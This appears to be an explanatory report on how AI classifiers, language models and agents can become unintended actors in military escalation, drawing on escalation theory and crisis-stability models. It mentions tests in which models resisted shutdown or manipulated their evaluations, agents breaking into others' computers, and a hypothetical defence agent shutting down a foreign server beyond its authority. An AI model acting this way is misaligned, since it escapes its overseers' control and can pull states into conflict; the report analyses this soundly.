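# AI systems as unintended actors in military escalation

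## Escalation and the chain of command

Military escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. States try to control it through a chain of command, the line of people through whom authority and orders pass. Armed forces now use AI at many points along that line to identify objects in satellite images, summarise reports, draft plans and, increasingly, carry out tasks in software. No AI system holds rank or authority, but an AI system can still change the course of a crisis because people act on its reports and recommendations, and because some systems act by themselves.

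### What counts as escalation

The phrase "regards as significant" causes trouble because the two sides may disagree about what is significant. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gave the idea its usual modern form in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which places the thresholds of escalation in the minds of the participants. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. NATO did not mean to escalate, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first cruise missiles of the conflict as a major step up in the war.

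Cold War strategists often pictured escalation as a ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, an American theorist of nuclear war, described one with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder fits deliberate escalation better than mistakes, since "you cannot fall up a ladder", as the RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* puts it. The study instead compares escalation to people crossing a steep mountainside with the worst violence at the bottom, where a slip can only take them down. Wars can escalate by accident, but they almost never de-escalate that way.

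Escalation is deliberate when a side crosses a threshold knowing that it is one. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy. (It brought the United States into the war instead, far sooner than Berlin had expected.)

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. When United Nations forces drove into North Korea in late 1950, their leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and the war went on for more than two years. Historians long assumed that China's threshold for intervening was the Yalu River, on the border. Later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, much farther south, so the threshold was hard to identify even decades later.

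Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken engagement. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Unauthorised escalation happens when someone escalates a conflict without the authority to do so. American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003 increased hostility and resistance to US forces across Iraq, which no national leader had wanted. *Dangerous Thresholds* classes this case as accidental, and the political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, also treats unauthorised use as accidental. There is good reason to separate unauthorised acts from accidents, because a person who disregards orders acts deliberately, and more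 reliable equipment will not stop him. Sometimes the evidence is too thin to tell which occurred. Neither commander ordered the first shot of the American Revolutionary War, at Lexington in April 1775, and because nobody knows who fired it, it may have been deliberate or accidental.

The distinctions matter because each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Deterrence, the threat that an act will cost more than it gains, works against an opponent who is choosing whether to escalate. It does nothing to stop an opponent who does not realise there is a choice to make, and who needs information instead. Preventing accidents requires dependable machinery, training and clear rules, while preventing unauthorised acts requires discipline. The remedies can also undermine each other. Measures meant to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and gestures meant to prevent misreading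 may lead a rival to think the other side is reluctant to fight.

Real cases mix different kinds of escalation. A government might deliberately retaliate, through proper channels, for an attack that never took place. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that this resembles accidental escalation in some ways, and Johnson observes that a false or manipulated assessment quickly makes it unclear who intended what. This is also the mixture a faulty AI system could most easily produce, since every person involved behaves as they should.

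RAND's *A Vocabulary of Escalation*, written for staff officers, reports that US Army doctrine and manuals offer no focused guidance on escalation risks from peacetime competition to open conflict. It also warns that autonomous systems may speed up decisions and so weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so.

### Who may use force

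US law sets out the American chain of command, which the Congressional Research Service describes in a *Defense Primer* (2026) for members of Congress on control and command of the military. Authority over forces in operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, who has also used the title Secretary of War since September 2025, and then to the combatant commanders. These are four-star officers, each responsible for operations in a region or for a function such as nuclear deterrence. Below them are the component commands of the Army, Navy and other services, and then ships, squadrons and battalions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass orders along but does not command any forces. Even Strategic Command, whose mission is to deter strategic attack, has only the task to "employ forces, as directed" from above, a phrase quoted in a companion *Defense Primer* (2026).

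A president cannot decide every use of force, so commanders follow rules of engagement, which are directives that state when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists among their purposes preventing undesired escalation, meaning forcing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. If the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander has reserved a weapon or tactic, units need that person's approval to use it. Commanders may use any other weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it.

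These limits do not apply to self-defence. A US unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. The *Operational Law Handbook* adds that personnel may judge imminence "at any level", that imminent need not mean immediate, and that forces should try to de-escalate if time permits but do not have to. A lieutenant reading a radar screen can therefore have full authority to make a judgement that pulls two countries into a fight. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything, so the decision to attack depends almost entirely on identifying them as members.

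Pre-delegation gives a subordinate or a system advance authority to use force under stated conditions. Standing rules on self-defence work similarly, although US doctrine treats self-defence as an inherent right. A nuclear example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. Accounts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to Horowitz's (2026) summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts say that the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to carry the order. People would still have launched the missiles, but the system would have determined that the condition for their authority had been met.

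### From warning to nuclear order

In the United States, only the President may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains in its paper on launch authority that the President may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey only legal orders, but in practice doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Members of Congress disagree about whether one person should hold this power.

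Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. By some estimates, it includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. Infrared satellites detect missile launches, radars track incoming objects, and a warning centre combines the data. US practice is to seek "dual phenomenology", meaning evidence from two independent sources that rely on different physics, because a fault that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time.

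If the warning looks real, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary, the chairman and other military leaders, who present their assessment and the options. An aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The President picks a plan or, if time permits, asks Strategic Command for another. The President then uses personal codes on a card to prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon, and the order goes out by satellite links and relay aircraft to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

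Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." A president can also wait, since American submarines at sea might well survive a first strike. A president who does not wait depends almost entirely on sensor data and how people have interpreted it.

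### Three kinds of military AI

Automation in nuclear systems dates from the 1960s, but the older software followed rules that people had written, such as triggering an alarm at a certain reading. Modern AI relies on machine learning, in which, as Horowitz explains, software finds patterns in data and works from those. People can't simply look up the rule behind a particular output, because nobody wrote it.

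A classifier sorts sensor data into categories. Engineers train it on examples, often labelled by people ("missile launcher", "truck", "nothing"), and it then assigns a label and a score to new images. Users choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. If they lower it, they catch more real launchers but also mistake more trucks for launchers.

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Staff can ask it to summarise a hundred intelligence reports, compare courses of action or draft an order. Its prose is fluent even when the content is wrong, so its errors are harder to notice than a mislabelled lorry. Software of either kind is called a decision-support system when it sorts information or recommends actions for a person who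 makes the decision.

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that pursues a user's goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. It issues a command to a program, reads the result, and picks the next command. Unlike a bad summary, which does no harm until someone believes it, a bad command can take effect before anyone has read it, unless a person has to approve each step.

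### Where militaries use them

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, issued the order in a memorandum known as the AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026), which sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the process of finding and striking targets). Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. The department's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among these models.

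In the memorandum, Hegseth says he wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, counts testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Department of War gave the projects six months to reach a first demonstration, to be carried out by the units meant to use the results. An order to build agents is weaker evidence than agents in the field, and most public information about AI in combat concerns classifiers and language models.

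That evidence comes largely from the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began striking on 28 February 2026. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, though many teams work at once and planners prepare many targets before a war starts. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, divides the work between AI systems. Object-detection models search imagery inside a targeting system called Maven, while Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, appears to serve as an interface that connects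 the parts and does not itself recommend targets.

There is less evidence about other countries. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. The article includes no other evidence for this claim.

David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, and Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. But that selection comes late in the process Defense One describes. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate then builds a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences before anyone writes an attack order.

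During the Iran campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed. The finding does not blame an AI model. Defense One infers that targeting had become too fast for people to check, which is plausible but not established. The case does show that the decisive step came before the strike was approved. Whoever approved it had the authority to do so, but the target had already been identified as a base from an outdated record.

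Most rules governing a chain of command concern who may give orders. Few cover the information passed up to commanders, which people and systems can supply without any authority. The requirement for two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning is a rare exception. A classifier that labels a building, or a language model that leaves an option off a list, has no authority, but it may settle a choice hours before the commander makes it. The commander still makes the final decision and is legally considered the one who decided.

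## What makes an AI system an unintended actor

This report uses "unintended actor" as a working term for an AI system that changes an escalation-relevant choice in a way that nobody with authority over that choice decided on. The term has no standing in law or doctrine. An escalation-relevant choice is any choice that can change whether or how far a conflict escalates, including a choice about what to report or recommend. Presidents make such choices, and so do analysts who send alarming reports to their superiors. When a commander orders a strike on a building that software has mislabelled, the commander's legal authority does not explain why the strike happened. An explanation has to include the software, even though the software did not make the decision.

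An AI system is an unintended actor when three things are true:

1. Its output or behaviour changed an escalation-relevant choice.
2. The choice would probably have differed without it.
3. Nobody with authority over the choice decided that the system should have that effect.

The first two conditions are similar, but a case can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose an AI summary persuades a hesitant admiral to send ships to sea, while a human analyst's report with the same message is already on its way. The summary changed the admiral's mind, but the ships would have sailed anyway. Investigators can rarely prove what would have happened otherwise, which is why the definition includes the word "probably". The fair comparison is with whatever the staff would have had in the time available, perhaps a slower and rougher human assessment, rather than with perfect knowledge.

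The condition about authority is harder to apply, because nobody decides that a system should make a mistake. A very narrow reading makes every error unauthorised, while a very broad one treats the decision to buy a system as authorising everything it later does. It makes more sense to ask which tasks the person in authority approved, against which targets, where and under what conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which a commander uses a ground robot to save a wounded soldier. The commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the events that the robot must report, then leaves the details to the robot. Nobody chose its exact path, but the commander authorised it to find one within those limits, and that authorisation would not cover a path through a neighbouring country.

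### An actor without intentions

None of the three conditions depends on whether a system has aims of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the disagreement over whether AI systems could have such aims in ways that matter strategically. The study, which was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, advises policymakers to check whether a proposal treats the relevant actor as "humans, human–AI systems, or AI systems themselves".

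One view is that AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, and that threats come from the people who use it. Another is that AI is becoming an autonomous power, and that a system could become a threat in its own right. The usual argument for the second view is that systems with very different goals may settle on similar intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal. The Federation of American Scientists cites controlled tests in which models resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation. Critics reply that many such tests use artificial settings that may encourage the behaviour, and that a model's ability to do something doesn't show that it is likely to do it unprompted.

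The definition works whichever side is right. A classifier with no strategic aims can still start a chain of events that ends in a missile strike. The Federation observes that even in the ordinary case, where people make every choice, they increasingly choose through systems that shape what appears "salient, feasible, urgent, or justified". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) goes further and describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines. That may be a good description, but the definition needs only the weaker claim that a system's output can change what people do.

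### What the term leaves out

An autonomous weapon that does what its commanders deployed it to do is not an unintended actor, however much damage it causes. The Soviet state would have chosen the result in advance if Perimeter, its system for passing on launch authority, had reacted to a nuclear attack as planned, but nobody would have chosen the result if the system had reacted to an earthquake.

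Plain malfunctions also differ from unintended action by an AI system. A drone whose engine fails may crash across a border and cause a crisis, but any drone with that engine would have crashed, whatever software was steering it. A malfunction usually leaves a broken part for an engineer to find, whereas false output from a language model may not. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”* that language models produce probable text, so models that generate falsehoods are doing "exactly what they were designed to do".

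Enemies can also misuse AI systems, for instance by corrupting sensor feeds or planting false examples in training data. If an enemy does this to make a warning system report an attack that isn't coming, the case should be called deception rather than unintended action, because the enemy is the actor and chose the effect. This holds even though a strict reading of the three conditions would include the case, since the enemy has no authority over its victim's choices. A captain who uses targeting software to fire on a ship against orders is likewise the actor, and has committed unauthorised escalation with the software as a weapon.

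These cases are less clear when the system's effect differs from what the deceiver wanted. An army might set out decoy vehicles to draw fire away from its real trucks, and its rival's classifier might label them as nuclear missile launchers preparing to fire. The army intended to deceive its rival, but not to suggest that it was preparing a nuclear launch. If the rival then puts its own nuclear forces on alert, the classifier is an unintended actor.

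### Four routes to a choice

Erskine and Miller describe two general ways AI can enter a decision to go to war. It can act by itself, as in automated self-defence, or it can support people who make the final decision. Each can be divided further. A system that supports people can supply a false premise or narrow their options, and a system that acts by itself can follow a rule someone approved in advance or do something nobody ordered.

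An AI system supplies a premise when someone treats its output as a fact, such as that a building is a barracks or that a ship is carrying weapons parts. People higher in the chain of command may then reason soundly from that premise to a disastrous order. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), something similar happened in 2026, when an AI-assisted report brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford. Schneider says that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

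This route may also spread the fastest. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023), a scholar of military technology, argues that AI works best where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, and that war usually offers neither. He therefore expects the most promising military uses to be in routine office work such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. This is less reassuring about escalation than about robot armies, because commanders get the premises for their decisions from intelligence analysis.

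Shaping the options is harder to detect, since every statement the system makes may be true. For example, software might rank possible responses to an incursion by how quickly each would disable the enemy's radars. A phone call to the other capital would not disable any, so it ranks last and is left off the list shown to the commander. The commander picks the mildest of the five options shown, all of them military. The list contains no factual errors, but it excludes diplomacy without anyone having decided to rule it out.

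Automatic responses depend on pre-delegation, in which a person decides in advance the conditions under which a system will act. Problems arise when events meet those conditions but aren't what the person who approved them had in mind. Erskine and Miller's examples are encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles and automated replies to cyber attacks.

The difficulty predates machine learning. Lindsay describes how David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a largely automated defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that the system could not be tested realistically before its first use. Navy programmers could fly out to a ship and repair faulty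 code, but a missile war might last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. Machine learning copes better with variety than the software Parnas was writing about, but it does not remove his point that people can only authorise in advance what they can foresee.

The last route is action that nobody ordered. An AI agent with a broad goal, such as keeping a network running, may break into someone else's computer, as several companies' agents did in 2026 without any government's instruction. The Federation compares a capable system with wide permissions to an insider threat, a person who is dangerous because they already have the passwords and know how the organization works. Such an agent can affect a crisis without having a military role if the affected government believes a rival state sent it.

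### Trying the test

A frigate is patrolling a disputed strait. Its classifier labels a wooden fishing boat as a missile boat, and a language model drafts three responses, all of which involve moving closer. The commander approves the identification, then the new course, then warning shots. Nothing happens without a signature. But the commander would probably have held off if a lookout had made the identification, and nobody decided that fishing boats should count as missile boats. The classifier is an unintended actor, even though a person approved every step. (The language model may be one as well, if the commander would otherwise have thought of keeping a distance.)

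An AI system can be an unintended actor even when its assessment is correct. For example, an agent that defends a naval base's network discovers that intruders are about to disable the base's radars. It traces them to a military server abroad and stops the attack by shutting the server down. But its instructions covered only the base's own network, and only the head of government could approve an operation in a foreign one. The rival state now has evidence of an attack on its armed forces. The agent meets all three conditions, because none of them depends on whether its assessment was accurate. The good outcome might persuade the government to grant the authority in future, but the agent did not have it when it acted.

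The test also covers mistakes that lead to restraint. If a system mislabels a rival's mobilisation as an annual exercise and a government cancels its own preparations in response, the system has changed a decision that affects escalation. A machine that refused a lawful order to fire could also change such a decision.

A person can have the authority to change an AI system's settings without having the authority to approve everything that results. Suppose a colonel lowers the score at which a classifier reports a missile launcher, knowing that false alarms will triple. One of those alarms leads the air force to disperse its nuclear bombers, and a rival sees this on satellite images and mistakes it for preparation to attack. The colonel accepted more false alarms only as reports for analysts to check. Only the head of government had the authority to disperse the bombers, and nobody had told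 that person about the new setting. The classifier was therefore an unintended actor in the decision to disperse. It would not have been one if the head of government had known about the setting and ordered dispersal on any alarm, because that policy, though reckless, would have been authorised.

### "AI is only a tool"

Someone could accept all these verdicts and still think the term is a mistake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

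1. A person approves every use of force that matters.
2. Whoever approves an action is its author, whatever information went into the decision.
3. A tool has no intentions and cannot answer for anything, so it cannot be an author.
4. Calling a tool an actor moves blame away from the people who deserve it.

So AI is only a tool, and responsibility stays human.

Much of this objection is right. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who credit AI with agency will let themselves "off the moral hook" for decisions about war. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise holds that responsibility remains with the people who decide when and how to use force. Lindsay also gives the objection some support, arguing that AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, while people supply the judgement about what they want. For example, a forecast can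 give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

The argument does not distinguish between causal influence, authority and responsibility. Influence is about what changed the choice, authority is about who was entitled to make it, and responsibility is about who should answer for it. These three questions can have different answers.

Automatic responses and agents can act before a person approves. Many other systems keep a human in the loop, which means they cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. But that approval may not give the person real control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a person's presence somewhere in the chain is not enough to preserve human authority. Staff must also be able to reject an output and see which model and data produced it, among other things. Automation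 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, further weakens approval as a check. Horowitz expects this bias to be worst in "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when users overestimate how well it works and stop looking for errors.

Lindsay adds that talk of a "man in the loop" overlooks the structure of real software, which is a "tangled mess of many loops, and loops within loops". Other people chose the training images, set the threshold and designed the summary page, and the person who gives final approval may know less about the output than any of them. Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement also fits AI systems less well than it did in 2023, because an agent that selects and carries out its own steps does more than fill in missing information.

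The second premise confuses authority with influence. If a colonel shells a village because a map shows a fort there, the colonel gave the order, but the map still influenced the decision. In that respect, the map is just like an unintended actor. But a mapmaker drew the fort, and anyone can inspect the map beforehand, whereas a classifier or language model produces a new output for each case, which often nobody has seen before it reaches the person who relies on it. This difference is one of degree, but it is large enough in practice to justify a separate term for AI.

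The third premise is true, at least of today's classifiers, and nothing in the definition conflicts with it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises a long debate about a "responsibility gap", the worry that it becomes unclear who is responsible when people and AI systems work together. Denying that the system had any influence doesn't close the gap. Acknowledging its influence doesn't have to excuse the people responsible for it, just as saying that a dog bit a visitor doesn't excuse the owner. People can also be responsible for deciding not to use AI. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise system in favour of a familiar but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm.

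In the case of the frigate, the commander may be to blame for not using binoculars. The office that waived the tests may also be to blame, or a supplier that knew its classifier did badly on wooden hulls. If an inquiry considers only who signed off, it will find only the commander at fault, and the next ship will use the same classifier.

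## Crisis stability and the pressure to strike first

A false report of an attack is most dangerous when the government that receives it thinks it must act immediately. Leaders have time to check the report if their country's weapons would survive an attack, but if they expect to lose most of their missiles in the first hour, they have a reason to fire at once, even though they would much rather have no war. AI systems can strengthen that reason without being connected to any nuclear weapon.

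### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling, working on this problem for RAND, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The argument is best known from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may fear that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and each further layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire first.

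Schelling modelled this as a game and found that mutual suspicion does not always build up. Each player has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each player and simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and minus *h* to the victim. If each player's chance of an unreasoned attack is below 1 − *h*, neither chooses to attack, and worrying about the other's worries adds nothing to the original risk. If one player's chance is above that limit, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacks too, so war is certain.

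A gradual spiral appears if two armed men shoot out of nervousness, since each becomes more nervous as he sees the other getting nervous. It can also appear among calm players who depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly adjust its system to miss fewer bombers, which produces more false alarms and a greater chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival now has more to fear and makes the same adjustment. These adjustments make war more likely even though neither government has decided to start one. Modern classifiers involve the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms.

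### A minimal model of pre-emption

Daniel Ellsberg, then also at RAND, worked out how sure a government would have to be of an attack before striking first looked better than waiting. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this probability the "critical risk". A simple version needs three quantities:

- *A* is the cost to a country of striking first, which includes whatever retaliation it then suffers.
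- *B* is the cost of being struck first.
- *p* is the chance, as its leaders see it, that the other side is about to strike.

Suppose a country that strikes loses *A* for certain, while a country that waits loses *B* with probability *p* and nothing if peace holds. The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × *B*. Pre-emption looks better when this is greater than *A*, which happens when *p* is greater than *A* divided by *B*.

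Suppose that *A* is 60 and *B* is 80. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.) The threshold is 60/80, or 0.75, so striking first looks better only if leaders are more than 75% sure of an attack. Now suppose each side acquires sensors that can find the other's missile launchers. Striking first destroys more of the enemy's missiles and weakens the retaliation, so *A* falls to 40. Being struck first means losing more of one's own missiles, so *B* rises to 100. The threshold drops to 0.40.

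| Who can find the other's launchers | *A* | *B* | Threshold for this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| This country only | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Its rival only | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Both sides | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |

If only one side has the sensors, the threshold still falls for both, because that side gains more by going first and the other loses more by waiting. Ellsberg found the same pattern in a proposal to place American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would be very useful in an American first strike, which gave Moscow more to fear from waiting and Washington more to gain from going first. Submarines and mobile missiles raise the threshold because they survive to retaliate. If one side's forces are so secure that attacking them saves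 the other side nothing, then *A* equals *B* for the other side and its threshold is 1, meaning it has no reason to pre-empt even when it is certain that an attack is coming.

This gives each side an interest in the safety of the other's weapons. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

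Even 0.40 is far higher than any leader's estimate of the chance of an attack on an ordinary day, so a low threshold is dangerous mainly when combined with an alarming report. Suppose that on a tense day leaders put the chance of an attack at 5%. Their warning system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 3% of days when no attack is coming. If it sounds an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 63%. Leaders with a threshold of 0.40 would then strike, while those with a threshold of 0.75 would wait.

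Now suppose the staff adjust the system so that it catches 99% of attacks but also gives false alarms on 10% of quiet days. An alarm then means only a 34% chance of attack, which is below even the lower threshold. But leaders who haven't been told about the adjustment will still take an alarm to mean a 63% chance, and those with the lower threshold will strike. The warning system would then be an unintended actor, like the classifier whose setting the colonel changed.

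The model leaves out a great deal. In a real crisis, waiting usually brings some loss even if no nuclear attack follows, because a country may be losing a conventional war. If peace on the available terms means a loss of *C*, the threshold becomes (*A* − *C*)/(*B* − *C*). With *A* at 40, *B* at 100 and *C* at 10, it falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Leaders can also do things other than strike or wait, such as disperse their bombers or call the other government. Each side's *p* depends on what it thinks the other side believes. Nobody can measure these losses, and some leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of *p*. Ellsberg, who called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions", adds that a government may act on impulse, or its subordinates may act without authority.

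Later analysts used the same comparison to assess real forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a side would fare by striking first with how badly it might fare by waiting, and argued that this was a more demanding test of nuclear forces than deterrence. They defined first-strike stability by what each superpower perceives about the other's motives. *A*, *B* and *p* are likewise subjective estimates. AI can change *A* and *B* by altering how vulnerable each side thinks it is, and *p* by altering what each believes about the other's intent. It can also change warning time, which the model omits but which limits how carefully each side can check *p*.

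### Threats that leave something to chance

Governments sometimes create a risk of war on purpose. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Schelling's answer was a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control, in effect saying "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." A country that sends troops into a disputed area creates some chance of a larger war, which its opponent can reduce by backing down. If that chance is one in twenty and the opponent goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both escape. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope, much like the mountainside in *Dangerous Thresholds*, rather than the edge of a cliff.

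The chance element comes from things like faulty information, panic and mechanical failure. An AI system that misreads an opponent's intent can add to it, but an error nobody knows about has no value as a threat. Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating a *recognisable* risk. In one of his examples, a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun speeds up until the hitchhiker agrees to throw the gun out of the window. This works because both men can tell how fast the car is going and the driver can pick a speed he is willing to risk. A leader who puts forces on alert as a signal can choose the level of risk this way only if they know how each side's software will behave during an alert.

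An armed force that has used a new AI system in one crisis without trouble also has only weak evidence that the system is safe. Schelling points out that someone who survives a round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is harmless.

### Conventional wars that endanger nuclear forces

Two countries may try hard to keep a war conventional and still put each other's nuclear weapons at risk. The political scientist Barry Posen developed this argument in an article on NATO's northern flank, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), described nuclear escalation as a natural accompaniment of conventional fighting on land, at sea or in the air.

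For example, a navy that hunts submarines to protect its convoys may sink one that carries nuclear missiles. An air force that destroys radars so its bombers can get through may disable the system that warns of a nuclear attack. The victim now has fewer weapons that would survive a first strike, which raises *B*. It also has reason to raise its estimate of *p*, because a country preparing a nuclear attack would begin much the same way. Better AI for finding submarines and guiding missiles would make such losses more likely and give countries more reason to fear them.

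Posen's other causes include the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and the "fog of war", the confusion of fighting with incomplete and contradictory information. Johnson extends both to AI, along with a third cause, the preference of many armed forces for offensive plans.

AI makes the security dilemma worse partly because software is hard to inspect from outside. Satellites can count a rival's launchers, but they can't show how good its image-recognition software is. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. He argues that whether American forces could destroy enough Chinese or Russian missiles to limit the damage of a nuclear war matters less than whether Beijing and Moscow believe they could. If they do, they may face "use it or lose it" pressure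 to fire their nuclear weapons before an attack destroys them, even if the American systems they fear work badly.

Johnson expects more data to increase uncertainty in a crisis, because leaders would have to absorb large amounts of unverified information quickly and would fall back on mental shortcuts. He cites the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false and doctored images spread on social media after a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir and encouraged calls for retaliation. The example is a weak test of his argument because the attack would have produced such calls anyway, and Johnson says that nobody has tested these techniques in a nuclear crisis. Still, false information is most likely to distort *p*, the belief about the other side's intent.

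SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives another reason to worry about *p* in a June 2025 paper on military AI outside nuclear weapon systems. AI is good at puzzles, such as working out where a ballistic missile will land, but much worse at mysteries, such as what a rival government intends. Software may correctly report that forty launchers have left their base, but the images could look the same whether the launchers left for an exercise, to avoid being destroyed or to prepare an attack. AI has improved since the paper came out, but it still has very few past nuclear crises from which to learn the difference.

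### Entangled weapons and warning systems

Nuclear and conventional forces are often hard to separate. Carnegie's *Entanglement*, a study by Russian and Chinese teams, uses the word "entanglement" for several related problems. Some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, the two forces may share bases and support, and conventional weapons can threaten nuclear weapons or the systems that control them.

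In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton examines how a conventional war could cause a nuclear war that nobody planned. He focuses on American early-warning satellites and radars, which help defend against conventional missiles as well as detect nuclear ones. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack them. Washington would then have less warning of a nuclear attack, and might conclude that the other side had blinded it in order to launch one, even if the strike was meant to win a conventional battle. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

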